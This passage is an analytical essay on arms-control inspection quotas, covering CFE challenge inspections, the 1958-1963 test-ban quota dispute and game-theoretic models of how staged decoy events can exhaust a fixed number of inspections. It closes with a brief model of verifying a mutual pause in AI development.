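Koulik and Kokoski calculated the odds of detecting a violation at declared sites. If 10% of one side's objects held excess equipment, 40 random inspections would find a violation 99% of the time. If only 1% did, 100 inspections would find one 63% of the time, and 300 would find one 95% of the time. They considered the 1% case unrealistic, because hiding a force 10% above the limits in so few places would mean holding about ten times the permitted equipment at each, which other monitoring would surely notice. Their figures assume that allies coordinate their visits, and they apply only to declared places, so they don't give the odds of finding an undeclared depot.

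The final percentages also reflected bargaining. The head of the Soviet delegation said inspecting 7% or 8% of objects would be enough, then offered 15% for the opening period and 10% per year afterwards to meet NATO's concerns. The Western European Union, a defence organisation of west European states, considered 10% a year sufficient. In *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a study for the US Department of Energy, Houser (1990) assumed that budgets and politics would lead both alliances to accept the least intrusive system possible. The agreed rates of 20% and 15% exceeded both the Soviet offer and the Western European Union's figure.

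### How states used the quotas

American planners had expected to carry out 60 to 150 inspections in the first 120 days. The shorter Soviet list and German unification, which moved East Germany's bases into a NATO country, reduced the number available. Most other allies also wanted a share. NATO's committee gave the United States 18% of the alliance's inspections, and the American estimate fell to 44 or 45.

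American teams carried out 44 inspections in nine countries. Only one, in Belarus, was a challenge inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is about 2% of American inspections, while the treaty let challenge inspections make up as much as 15% of a host's quota. The Federation's *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue* records that American teams made 17 inspections in the second year of weapons reductions, 14 of them at declared sites, so at most three were challenge inspections.

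If other countries requested as few challenge inspections as the United States did, a few decoys would not have exhausted the allowance. But the low use means nobody tested the rules under pressure. The American teams were mostly checking new declarations at a time when the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and relations between the two sides were good.

Inspectors had more trouble with the boundaries of declared sites. When an American team arrived at Praslavice in the Czech Republic in July 1993 to inspect a tank regiment, the host's diagram included only the regiment's own part of the base in the declared site. Russian officials had taken a similar position earlier. The American team leader recorded the disagreement and completed the inspection. Anything outside the boundary was open only to a challenge inspection, which the host could refuse. A host could therefore gain the right to refuse inspection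 of some buildings by drawing a tighter boundary, without building a decoy or using up any of the quota.

Russia came to regard the inspections as too intrusive and tried to foil Western ones when it could, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, after NATO's members declined to ratify an updated version of the treaty, and announced in March 2015 that it was halting participation completely, according to doc.surf's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. It formally withdrew in 2023, and almost all the other parties have suspended their own participation. The counting rules protected inspectors who were refused or delayed at a particular site, but offered no remedy against a state that stopped accepting inspections altogether.

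## Should the quota rise with the number of suspicious events?

The CFE quota grew with the number of units a state declared. In talks on banning all nuclear tests between 1958 and 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether a quota should grow with the number of suspicious events, and they failed to agree on how many inspections an underground ban needed. A quota that rises with suspicious events keeps decoys from diluting the inspections, but its cost and intrusion can grow without limit. A fixed quota limits both, but a violator can use it up. In 1961 the United States proposed a variable quota with a minimum and a maximum, which would have handled a moderate number of decoys at a predictable cost.

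### Earthquakes that might have been bombs

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station first moves upward. In an earthquake, the ground at some stations first moves downward. In 1958 this was the only accepted way to tell the two apart, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). When a signal was weak, background noise hid the first movement and the event stayed unexplained. Station records could show that some events were earthquakes, but not that any event was a nuclear explosion. Fisk reported in 1961, for a panel of American scientists and officers, that only a site inspection might show that (*Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*).

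Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations, which they expected to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* says their plan also included inspecting places where the network could not tell a natural event from a nuclear one. Soviet scientists expected about 20 such unidentified events a year, and the Americans expected about 100.

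New American test data soon pushed the estimates up. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that there would be 700 to 3,000 a year, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales note that it was clear by the early 1970s that the true figure for those two countries was about zero.

### A percentage or a political number

At the 1958 meeting, Western scientists suggested inspecting every suspicious event that the stations could not identify. Soviet scientists wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. The following year, Senator Hubert Humphrey (1959) called the number of inspections the one real issue left.

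The U.S. State Department's *Tabs A and B to Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals* (1960) contain a draft instruction to American negotiators that set the quota as a percentage of seismic events. The treaty would ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts then equated with about 20 kilotons. Inspectors could visit 20% of the unidentified events above that threshold. If the two sides could not agree on how to identify earthquakes, inspectors could instead visit 10% of all the events that the network located. Either rule would mean 10 to 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and the number would fall automatically as seismology improved. The United States would also accept a fixed number if the two sides derived it from the percentage and the latest estimates.

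Soviet leaders wanted a small number of inspections, set by political decision. They regarded inspectors as potential spies, and a percentage of suspicious events would not have told them how many inspections to expect. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, thought the Soviet Union very unlikely to accept a treaty that began with 20 inspections a year and might later require several hundred.

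The two sides' figures changed as follows, according to Richards and Zavales, the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, and Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003).

| Date | Western position on yearly inspections in the Soviet Union | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Every suspicious unidentified event | Case by case, with a veto |
| Early 1960 | A percentage, expected to give about 20 | A number set politically |
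| April 1961 | 12 to 20, depending on the number of unidentified events | Three |
| November 1961 | No change | None |
| End of 1962 | Eight to ten | Two or three |
| Early 1963 | Seven | Two or three |
| July 1963 | Seven | None |

The official history by ACDA (2025), the American disarmament agency of the period, describes Khrushchev's offer of two or three inspections as a "political concession". American negotiators still defended their own number as technical. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records the agency's director, William Foster, insisting that the quota was related to the number of unidentified events. The Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko replied that the United States had already halved its demand, and he argued that this showed the earlier figure had no foundation.

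Fedorenko had a point, because a fixed number derived from an estimate keeps the estimate's errors. In March 1963 the Romanian delegate quoted American politicians as admitting that their government had relied for years on earthquake records from 1932 to 1936, and that the results contained a "monumental error". Charles Stelle, the American delegate, had answered that the government used the best data it had at the time.

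Foster also objected that a quota of three would in practice leave only two inspections for most of the year, because the inspecting state would have to save one until almost the end. Saving one inspection would take up a third of that quota but only a seventh of a quota of seven.

By then the gap was mostly political. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, according to Burr and Montford, and some participants thought five was the logical compromise. The National Academies account suggests neither leader felt secure enough at home to propose it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) concludes that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Khrushchev withdrew his offer on 2 July 1963, saying the West would use inspections for espionage. The treaty signed that August left underground tests legal, so neither side ever tried out its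 quota.

### The terms attached to the seven

Secretary of State Dean Rusk said in March 1963 that the debate over numbers was largely theoretical until the two sides had settled "the number of what?" A few days later Stelle set out the American answer. The smaller the quota, he argued, the more each visit had to deter cheating and build confidence. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963) gives his terms:

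- **Choice of events.** The United States and Britain would choose which Soviet events to inspect, and the Soviet Union would choose events on their territory.
- **Evidence.** The inspecting state would first submit data from at least four seismic stations to locate the event, and state that the agreed criteria did not identify it as natural. The host could then offer an explanation.
- **Exclusions.** The criteria would rule out events deeper than 60 kilometres, some large events under the deep ocean, and the foreshocks and aftershocks of certain large earthquakes.
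- **Area.** Inspectors could search 500 square kilometres from low-flying aircraft, on the ground and below it. If they wanted to drill, they had to give notice within five weeks.
- **Team.** About 14 technical experts would come from the inspecting side, along with others from countries outside both alliances.
- **Automatic stations.** The Soviet Union would host seven unmanned seismic stations with sealed instruments, which foreign staff would check up to eight times a year.
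- **Sensitive sites.** The host could keep the team out of a defence installation. The inspecting state could then carry on around it or cancel without losing an inspection from its quota. If the host abused this right to exclude sites, that could be grounds for leaving the treaty.

Hearing the host's explanation first would have saved some visits. The large search area would also have helped, since one team could have checked several suspicious events close together. But the outline restored an inspection only when the host had excluded an installation, so a visit that found an ordinary earthquake, or a blast staged to attract inspectors, would still have used up one of the seven inspections.

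The Soviet Union never said whether it accepted these terms. One of its allies told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that discussing technical details was academic until the two sides had agreed on the quota. The United States would not lower its proposed quota without knowing what an inspection included, but the Soviet Union would not discuss that until the quota was settled.

### How decoys affect each rule

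Suppose one unexplained event in a given year is a secret test, and inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. The two assumptions about inspectors are crude, because they would use intelligence to choose events and the Fisk panel could not quantify the chance that a visit would identify a test, but they allow us to compare the rules. The last column applies the 20% rate with the minimum of 12 and maximum of 20 inspections that the United States proposed in 1961.

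| Unexplained events in the year | Fixed quota of seven | 20% of events | 20%, but at least 12 and at most 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 visits, 47% chance | 3 visits, 20% chance | 12 visits, 80% chance |
| 60 | 7 visits, 12% chance | 12 visits, 20% chance | 12 visits, 20% chance |
| 120 | 7 visits, 6% chance | 24 visits, 20% chance | 20 visits, 17% chance |
| 300 | 7 visits, 2% chance | 60 visits, 20% chance | 20 visits, 7% chance |

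If 60 unexplained events occur naturally and a violator stages another 60, the chance of catching the test under the fixed quota halves, because the seven visits are spread over twice as many events. The staged events help the violator even if they don't attract all seven visits.

Under the percentage rule, the same 60 decoys don't reduce the share of events inspected, because visits double along with events. They also bring 12 more foreign teams into the country. Khrushchev would have had a strong reason to avoid that, since he later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. An honest host would have a reason to share seismic data and accept more stations, because every event it helped to explain would reduce the number of visits.

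The extra visits would strain the inspectorate, as under the CFE formula. If each visit took five weeks, one team could make about ten a year, so 12 visits would need two teams and 60 would need six. The quota would also be unpredictable for honest hosts. The Fisk panel expected the number of unidentified events to vary by about a factor of two from year to year, so a quota of 12 could become 24 without anyone cheating.

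A percentage quota also gives the inspecting side a reason to call more events suspicious. At a rate of 20%, relabelling 50 earthquakes as unexplained adds ten inspections. The two sides had already disagreed about how to classify events in late 1959. Soviet experts wanted to count an event as an earthquake if it occurred in a densely populated area, and to inspect only events that showed positive signs of an explosion. Western experts said that no such signs were known. The Soviet side complained that the Western criteria would have opened most recorded events to inspection.

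The breadth of the criteria for suspicious events matters less under a fixed quota, because broader criteria give inspectors more places to choose from but no additional visits. The United States could therefore let each side select the events in 1963, when it was asking for seven inspections. Had the quota been a percentage of suspicious events, the same arrangement would have let the inspecting state increase its own quota.

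Washington's alternative, a quota of 10% of all located events, would have removed most of that temptation, because a located event counts however it is classified. But it is weaker against decoys. Both versions were expected to produce the same number of visits, which implies about twice as many located events as unidentified ones. If 50 of 100 located events are unidentified, inspectors get 10 visits, enough for 20% of the unidentified events. If the violator stages 50 more, inspectors get only 15 visits for 100 unidentified events, or 15%.

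Jacobson and Stein considered letting a panel of scientists adjust the terms of a treaty as technology changed. Neither government had shown much interest in this. The panel could change the balance of the bargain without the governments' consent, and the talks had shown that scientists could plausibly interpret the same data in many ways. A periodic review would leave the decision with governments but would amount to renegotiating the terms.

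### A floor and a ceiling

The 1961 proposal dealt with part of this problem by setting a minimum quota of 12 and a maximum of 20. At a 20% rate, the minimum applies up to 60 unexplained events and the maximum from 100 upward. If there were 60 natural events, a violator would have to stage 40 to reach the maximum, and 140 in total to halve the chance of detection from 20% to 10%. Under a fixed quota of seven, staging 60 would halve the chance. The host would know that it could never receive more than 20 teams, and the inspectorate would know how many people to hire.

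Once the quota reaches its ceiling, it behaves like any other fixed quota, so the ceiling has to be well above the number of false alarms in a bad year. Otherwise, an active earthquake season would use up the margin intended for decoys.

The floor matters when there are few suspicious events. The Fisk panel estimated that moving the Soviet stations into earthquake zones, and perhaps adding three or four more, could reduce the unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 to between 14 and 18 a year. A 20% rate would then have allowed about three inspections, the number Moscow proposed. A floor of 12 would have let inspectors visit most of the events. Without a floor, a percentage quota allows fewer inspections as monitoring improves, even though each remaining suspicion becomes more informative.

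Staged events could also come in a burst. A quota set as a yearly percentage of unexplained events would therefore work best if it grew during the year, adding one visit for every five such events. A burst of decoys in January would then add visits that same month. No negotiator is known to have proposed this.

### Did anyone expect staged events?

Searches of open sources found no negotiator or adviser who warned that the Soviet Union might stage events to use up the quota. American experts studied cheating closely, but they concentrated on ways to hide a test rather than on decoys, which would make something innocent look like a test. The Fisk panel listed small explosions below the detection limit, explosions in large underground cavities that muffled the signal, and tests in space with or without shields. It also called disguising an explosion as an earthquake "a remote possibility".

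Foster's remark about saving one inspection shows that officials worried about running out, though he did not mention deception. The closest match to deliberate exhaustion is Dresher's theoretical study, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), which allowed for a violator tampering with the set of events from which inspectors choose.

The idea was plausible. In March 1960 the Soviet Union set off 660 tons of conventional explosive underground in what is now Kyrgyzstan, and Soviet sources reported that the shock matched that of a five-kiloton nuclear test. The American physicist Albert Latter refused to accept this without more details, but Richards and Zavales find the comparison about right and put both at a magnitude of around 4.5. Under the treaty then being discussed, the blast would not have counted because it was below the 4.75 threshold. The comprehensive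 ban that the United States proposed in 1962 had no threshold.

Perhaps nobody raised the subject because earthquakes already caused more unexplained events than inspectors could visit. With 60 such events a year and seven inspections, at least 53 would have gone unvisited, so a violator had little reason to add more. Decoys would have become useful only after seismologists had learned to identify most of the earthquakes, which Richards and Zavales date to the late 1960s, several years after the argument over the quota had ended.

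## How many inspections are enough if the other side can add decoys?

No fixed number of inspections is enough if the other side can add decoys freely. To keep the same chance of finding a violation, inspectors must increase their visits in proportion to the number of suspicious sites, real or staged. With 18 visits, they are certain to find one real site among 18 suspicious ones, but have only a 20% chance of finding it among 90. A small quota can still deter cheating if a violator would lose much more by being caught than it would gain by succeeding. Mathematicians have studied limited inspections since the early 1960s, but nearly all their models treat false alarms as accidents rather than something the violator can produce at will.

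### One real site among many

Imagine that a state hides one violation and stages k decoys, which inspectors cannot tell from the real site without a visit. The inspectors have m visits. They choose sites at random and always recognise the violation when they reach it. Each of the k + 1 sites is equally likely to be among those they visit, so their chance of finding the violation is

m / (k + 1)

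or 100% if they have at least as many visits as there are sites. The table uses 18 visits, the yearly quota under New START.

| Decoys | Suspicious sites | Chance of finding the violation with 18 visits | Visits needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 18 | 100% | 17 |
| 35 | 36 | 50% | 33 |
| 89 | 90 | 20% | 81 |
| 179 | 180 | 10% | 162 |

With a quota of 18 visits, inspectors can check the violation site and 17 decoys, so the first 17 decoys do not protect the violation. The next 18 halve the inspectors' chance of finding it, and each further halving requires the violator to double the number of suspicious sites. To keep a 90% chance, inspectors need nine more visits for every ten decoys added. Because the treaty fixes the quota, inspectors cannot add visits when a violator adds decoys during the year.

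Some departures from these assumptions help the inspectors. If the state splits its violation between two of the 90 sites, 18 visits have a 36% chance of finding at least one of them. Inspecting over several years can also help. If the violation and the decoys stay where they are, and inspectors skip sites they have already cleared, their chance of finding the violation rises to 40% after two years and 60% after three. If the state rearranges everything each year, the chance after three years is 49%. If the violation ends within a year, the inspectors get only one round of 18 visits.

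If inspectors recognise the violation only 80% of the time, their chance of finding it with 18 visits to 90 sites falls from 20% to 16%, and they could not reach 90% even by visiting every site. A country that already has 40 innocent places that look suspicious needs only 49 decoys, not 89, to bring the total to 90. Remote checks can reduce that total by clearing sites before a visit.

### When cheating stops paying

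Inspectors do not have to find every violation if the risk of being caught is enough to put the state off. Let G be what the state gains from a violation that nobody detects, and L what it loses if inspectors catch it, both compared with complying. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. Cheating therefore does not pay once p reaches

G / (G + L)

This is the condition that Lippitz and Strait derived, simplified by assuming that inspectors never accuse an honest state. In their notation, G is 1 − V₃ and L is V₃ − V₂.

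When the gain equals the loss, the threshold is 50%. With 35 decoys, 18 visits give exactly a 50% chance. One more decoy lowers it to 48.6%, so 36 decoys are enough to defeat 18 visits.

| Loss if caught, compared with the gain | Detection chance that deters | Decoys that defeat 18 visits | Visits that deter a state with 89 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 67% | 27 | 60 |
| Equal | 50% | 36 | 45 |
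| Twice as large | 33% | 54 | 30 |
| Four times as large | 20% | 90 | 18 |
| Nine times as large | 10% | 180 | 9 |

A heavier penalty can therefore substitute for more visits. If the loss is four times the gain, 18 visits deter a state with 89 decoys, even though inspectors would miss the violation four times out of five.

False accusations make decoys more effective because they make complying less attractive. In the earlier example of Lippitz and Strait's formula, V₂ was 0.3 and V₃ was 0.7. With those values, a violator needs 42 decoys to defeat 18 visits if inspectors never accuse an honest state, but only 37 if they do so 5% of the time.

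The size of L depends on what other governments do after they catch a violator. In the RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Ikle (1960) distinguished four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without a treaty, and measures that go further. If other governments only restore that situation, the violator loses only what the treaty was worth to it. If it valued the treaty little, most of the deterrence has to come from the other consequences.

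*Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) summarises a model by Haphuriwat and colleagues, who found that partial inspection can deter in theory but may not in practice. Unless the inspecting side imposes high retaliation costs, it will probably have to inspect everything.

Nobody can measure G and L precisely. Drawing on a fellowship at the US arms control agency, Ruckle (1992) reports in *Inspection in Arms Control* that analysts usually briefed officials on the probability of detection under various assumptions, and the officials judged the rest by intuition. Attacking the assumed gains and losses was one of the easiest ways to discredit a proposal. Ruckle advised model builders to try a range of values, as the table does, because a single pair would hide how much the required quota can vary, which here is from nine visits to 60.

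The threshold applies to the total chance of detection, and challenge inspections supply only part of that. *A Network Methodology For Evaluation Of Treaty Verification Options* (Edmunds and Strait, 1989), a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study, divides a secret weapons programme into steps such as making components, assembling them and deploying the weapon. It assigns each step a chance of escaping detection and assumes that the violator chooses the route least likely to be detected. In its example, the best method of making components escapes detection 90% of the time and the best method of assembling them does so 70% of the time, so a violator gets through both steps undetected 63% of the time.

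Suppose the finished weapon is at one of 90 suspicious sites and inspectors have 18 visits. The visits alone have a 20% chance of finding it. With a 63% chance of escaping the other two means of detection, the violator escapes all three 0.63 × 0.8 = 50.4% of the time. The total chance of detection is therefore 49.6%, almost enough to deter a state that would gain as much from escaping detection as it would lose from being caught. This assumes that the three chances are independent, but they may not be if the state uses decoys, because a state that is good at staging false sites may also be good at hiding real factories.

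The same analysis shows where extra monitoring would be wasted. Edmunds and Strait's violator has a second way to assemble components, which escapes detection 60% of the time. Closing it off would change nothing, because the violator already prefers the other way.

### Inspecting events as they happen

In the cases so far, all the suspicious sites existed at once. Under a nuclear test ban, tremors would occur one after another, and inspectors would have to decide whether to visit the site of each one before they knew what would come next. Dresher analysed this problem for RAND in 1962 using game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on the other's.

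In Dresher's model, n events occur in sequence and the inspector may visit m of them. The state may commit a violation at one event or comply throughout. It knows how many visits the inspector has and sees each visit as it happens. A visit always catches a violation at that event.

The inspector scores 1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the state complies. The state's score is the negative of the inspector's, so its gain from cheating equals its loss if caught. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) uses these payoffs when restating Dresher's result. *On the Inspection Game* (Ferguson and Melolidakis) uses 1, 0 and ½ instead, which is the same game on another scale, since doubling each number and subtracting one gives 1, −1 and 0.

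Write v(n, m) for the inspector's average score when n events and m visits remain and both sides play as well as they can. Each event has four possible outcomes:

| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | v(n − 1, m − 1) | 1 |
| Inspector does not visit | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

Each side does best by acting at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain from switching. Solving for those probabilities gives the recursion

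v(n, m) = [v(n − 1, m) + v(n − 1, m − 1)] / [v(n − 1, m) − v(n − 1, m − 1) + 2]

The calculation of v(n, m), where n is the number of events remaining and m is the number of visits left, starts from two cases. If no visits are left and at least one event remains, the state cheats safely, so v(n, 0) = −1. If there is a visit for every remaining event, the state complies, so v(n, m) = 0 whenever m is at least n.

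For two events and one visit, the recursion gives (0 − 1)/(0 + 1 + 2) = −1/3. For three events and one visit, it gives (−1/3 − 1)/(−1/3 + 1 + 2) = −1/2. Adding one event, natural or staged, therefore raises the violator's average gain from 1/3 to 1/2.

### Why inspectors should randomise and hold visits back

With two events and one visit, any predictable plan fails, and the inspector scores −1. If the inspector always visits the first event, the state waits and cheats at the second. If the inspector always saves the visit for the second, the state cheats at the first.

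The best plan is to visit the first event with a probability of one third and otherwise save the visit for the second. A state that cheats at the first event succeeds two thirds of the time and fails one third of the time, for an average gain of one third. A state that waits finds the visit already used one third of the time and cheats safely. The rest of the time, it sees that the visit is still available and complies. Its average gain is again one third, so it cannot benefit from guessing the inspector's plan.

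With three events, the inspector should visit the first with a probability of 25%, the second with 25% and the third with 50%. The last gets more weight because an unused visit deters the inspected state until the end. William Foster assumed in the test-ban talks that an inspecting state would always save a visit until almost the end, but under Dresher's solution it does so only some of the time.

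The comparison below applies the model to 18 visits, with the gain and the loss both set at 1. If the state would lose on average by cheating, it complies and gains nothing.

| Suspicious events or sites | State's average gain if all the sites exist at once | State's average gain if events come in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 90 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

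Whether sites appear all at once or one after another makes little difference when decoys are numerous, but it matters more around the deterrence threshold. Eighteen visits to 36 simultaneous sites are just enough to deter a state whose gain from cheating undetected equals its loss from being caught. If the same 36 sites come one after another, the state still expects to gain 0.12. Ferguson and Melolidakis's results show that this extra gain comes from the state's option not to cheat while visits remain. If the state must cheat at some point, the inspector's chance of catching it is m/n, even when the state watches every visit.

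In Dresher's model, a quota smaller than the number of events can make the incentive to cheat very small but never eliminates it, because the visits might run out before the events do. With 24 visits for 36 events, the average gain from cheating falls to 0.006, so almost no real violation would be worthwhile. A treaty whose suspicious events arrive over time would need a quota somewhat larger than m/(k + 1).

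Von Stengel extended the model to a state that plans several violations of different value, such as repeated thefts of nuclear material that together yield enough for a bomb. When the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the inspector's best probabilities depend only on how many events and visits remain, so the inspector does not need to know whether the state has already cheated undetected. With 18 visits and 90 events, the inspector should visit the first event with a probability of 19.7%, just below the 20% that an even spread would give.

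### Announcing the odds

An inspector can do better by announcing the inspection probabilities in advance and being bound by them. Michael Maschler showed this in 1966 for a state planning one violation. In his model, the inspector loses something even when it catches a violation, because the treaty has failed to prevent it. The inspector commits to letting a random device decide at each event whether to inspect. The state then complies while any visits remain and cheats once they run out.

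The figure of 0.61 for 18 visits and 90 events is therefore also the chance that the visits run out before the last event. An inspector who follows the best available plan faces this risk even without being fooled by any particular decoy. Doubling the quota to 36 visits cuts the chance to 0.23, and raising it to 45 cuts it to 0.08.

The inspecting side would find it hard to keep inspecting at the announced odds. Those odds give the state its reason to comply, so the inspecting side would have to make visits even when it expected to find nothing. A government would be tempted to save those visits for when it had a stronger suspicion. It would also have to justify a challenge inspection, which amounts to an accusation, by pointing to a random draw.

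Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix the frequency of inspections rather than their number, and use a public random device to decide which events to inspect. If each suspicious event had a 20% chance of inspection, a violator could not exhaust the quota, because the chance would stay at 20% however many events came before. As with the percentage quota proposed for the test ban, the cost would rise with the number of decoys. A frequency of 20% would deter only a state that stood to lose at least four times as much if caught as it might gain by violating the treaty undetected.

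### Long visits or short ones

Inspectors with limited working days must also decide how thoroughly to search each place. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, studied an inspector who divides effort between two states and may miss a violation. The inspector should choose one state at random and concentrate on it if each additional hour in a state is worth more than the last, but spread the effort across both if each additional hour is worth less.

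The same reasoning applies to decoys. Suppose a team has time for 18 full visits or 36 half-length ones, and a half-length visit finds a violation 80% of the time. If there are 90 suspicious sites, the half-length visits have a 32% chance of finding the violation, compared with 20% for the full visits. If a half-length visit finds a violation only 30% of the time, the chance drops to 12%. Short visits therefore work better when the violation, such as a building full of machinery, is too large to hide from a quick search.

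If a quota counts visits, inspectors can't save any of it by keeping a visit short, because a short visit uses as much of the quota as a long one. A quota measured in inspector-days would let them do so. Avenhaus and Kilgour similarly found that limits fixed in advance could waste a good deal of inspection effort.

Deutsch and colleagues found that, in a game with many sites, an inspector with more resources can end up with a worse result. In a small example built on their formulas, a state gains 3 from a successful violation at site A and loses 1 if inspectors catch it. At site B, it gains 1 or loses 3. If the inspector can make a visit 49% of the time, the best plan is to watch only A. The state still prefers A, and the inspector catches it 49% of the time. If the inspector can make a visit 51% of the time, watching only A would make it slightly less attractive to the state than an unwatched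 B. The state then divides its violations evenly between the two sites, and the inspector catches only about 26% of them.

The extra inspection lowers the state's average gain from 1.04 to 0.98, but only by moving some of the violations to a less valuable place. The number of violations caught is therefore a poor measure of how well a quota works, and a low number of successful visits does not by itself show that decoys are working.

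### What governments want besides catching cheats

An adequate chance of detection may require 81 visits, but a treaty will allow that many only if both governments accept them at home. Ruckle describes each side in a negotiation as a mixture of five goals, personified as an inspector, an evader, a diplomat, a spy and a counterspy. The inspector wants to show that the other side is not cheating, while the evader wants to keep its own side's option to cheat. The diplomat values contact and trust. The spy wants to use inspections to collect intelligence on everything in reach, and the counterspy wants to protect the state's secrets, including those unrelated to the treaty.

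These goals produce alliances within a government and between the negotiating sides. The inspector and the spy favour frequent inspections, while the evader and the counterspy oppose them. A precise definition of what inspectors may look at appeals to the inspector and the counterspy but not to the evader or the spy. Because inspection rights are reciprocal, an official who asks for more visits abroad also has to overcome opposition from colleagues who would have to host more visits in return.

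A visit that exposes a decoy is wasted for the inspector, but it may still let the inspecting side's spies learn about other secrets nearby, which the host's counterintelligence officers want to prevent. A state with many secrets near its suspicious sites would therefore risk more by using decoys than the formula implies.

Ruckle doubted that a determined violator would let inspectors make a clear discovery when the stakes were high. Airports would close or "epidemics will break out" to keep inspectors out, and if they found evidence anyway, the violator would say they were mistaken or had invented it. Ruckle's example was the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which American officials insisted for years violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet Union repeatedly denied this before its foreign minister admitted it. Even if a government treated a blocked inspection as a violation, its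 main threat would be to abandon the treaty, which would harm both sides.

Ruckle's *The Upper Risk of an Inspection Agreement*, another 1992 paper, proposes measuring an inspection agreement by the value of the game it creates, assuming that both sides play well. For Dresher's model with 18 visits, the value to the violator is 0.12 with 36 events and 0.61 with 90. A negotiator who rated the quota on the 0.12 figure would badly overrate it if the other side could stage 54 more events.

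### Models in which the violator creates the false alarms

Dresher recognised that a violator might tamper with the events, but in the model that later mathematicians adopted, both sides know the number of events from the start and neither can change it. Von Stengel lists a random number of "suspicious events" as a possible extension still to be worked out, but in that version chance would set the number, not the violator.

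The field's history helps explain the gap. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides it into three phases. From about 1961 to 1968, mathematicians concentrated on a nuclear test ban and paid less attention to errors in the data. After 1968 they worked on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspectors compare a plant's accounts of its nuclear material with their own measurements. Small differences arise by accident, so the mathematicians modelled false alarms as a statistical problem. From 1985, new treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons raised more political questions, as did the failures to detect nuclear programmes in Iraq and North Korea.

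*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), a survey of the field, presents inspection as an extension of a statistical test in which the inspected state may deliberately influence the result. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) allows for false alarms when an inspector announces the procedure in advance. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes "imperfect inspection" games with fixed probabilities of false alarms and missed violations. False alarms harm an honest state in these games, whereas a violator with decoys benefits from them and can decide how many there will be.

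Kilgour's *Optimal cheating and inspection strategies under a chemical weapons treaty* gives the violator more to decide. A state with one declared plant chooses how much to cheat, while an inspector with a few short-notice visits chooses when to come. More cheating brings a larger gain but is easier to detect. The model has no second site, so the state cannot draw the inspector elsewhere.

Searches of open sources found no published treaty-inspection game in which the inspected state chooses how many decoys to stage. The nearest models come from computer security and military planning. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021) surveys games in which a network's owner sets up fake targets, such as honeypots (decoy computers meant to attract intruders). In one game, an attacker can ask in each round whether a particular device is real, and the defender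 can disguise the answer. The attacker is in a similar position to an arms inspector, but is much better off because it can keep asking, while the inspector has 18 visits a year.

*Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024) covers decoys, such as rubber tanks, that armies use to mislead enemy scouts. A side that sent only false signals would give itself away, so it must sometimes send true ones. In the extreme case, half the signals should be true and half false, which gives the scouts the least information. Decoys are most effective against an unsuspecting player who can force engagements and tries to exploit that ability. An inspecting state that challenges every suspicious site, as the inspector does in Lippitz and Strait's model, would be vulnerable in much the same way.

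It is easy to add a choice of decoys to the simple calculation with which this section began. Suppose each decoy costs the violator an amount d to build, the gain equals the loss, and inspectors have 18 visits. With k decoys, cheating is worth on average

G − 36G/(k + 1) − kd

If decoys are free, the violator should build as many as it can. If each costs 0.1% of G, it does best with about 189 and keeps 62% of the gain. At 0.5% of G, it does best with about 84 and keeps 16%. Once a decoy costs more than about 0.7% of G (1/142), cheating isn't worthwhile with any number of decoys. A charge on each exposed decoy would also make decoys less worthwhile.

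Extra visits lower the cost at which decoys stop being worthwhile. With 36 visits, that threshold is only about 0.35% of G, the gain from the violation. A treaty does not need a visit for every decoy that a state could build, as long as convincing decoys are expensive relative to G. This condition is hard to meet when the violation could be decisive, because even a very expensive decoy may cost less than 0.7% of G.

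*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to estimate how decoys would affect an agreement on AI. It models two rival powers that pause development of the most advanced AI. They can cooperate only while the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either gains from the pause. Computing power keeps growing, so a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In Gan's illustrative example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

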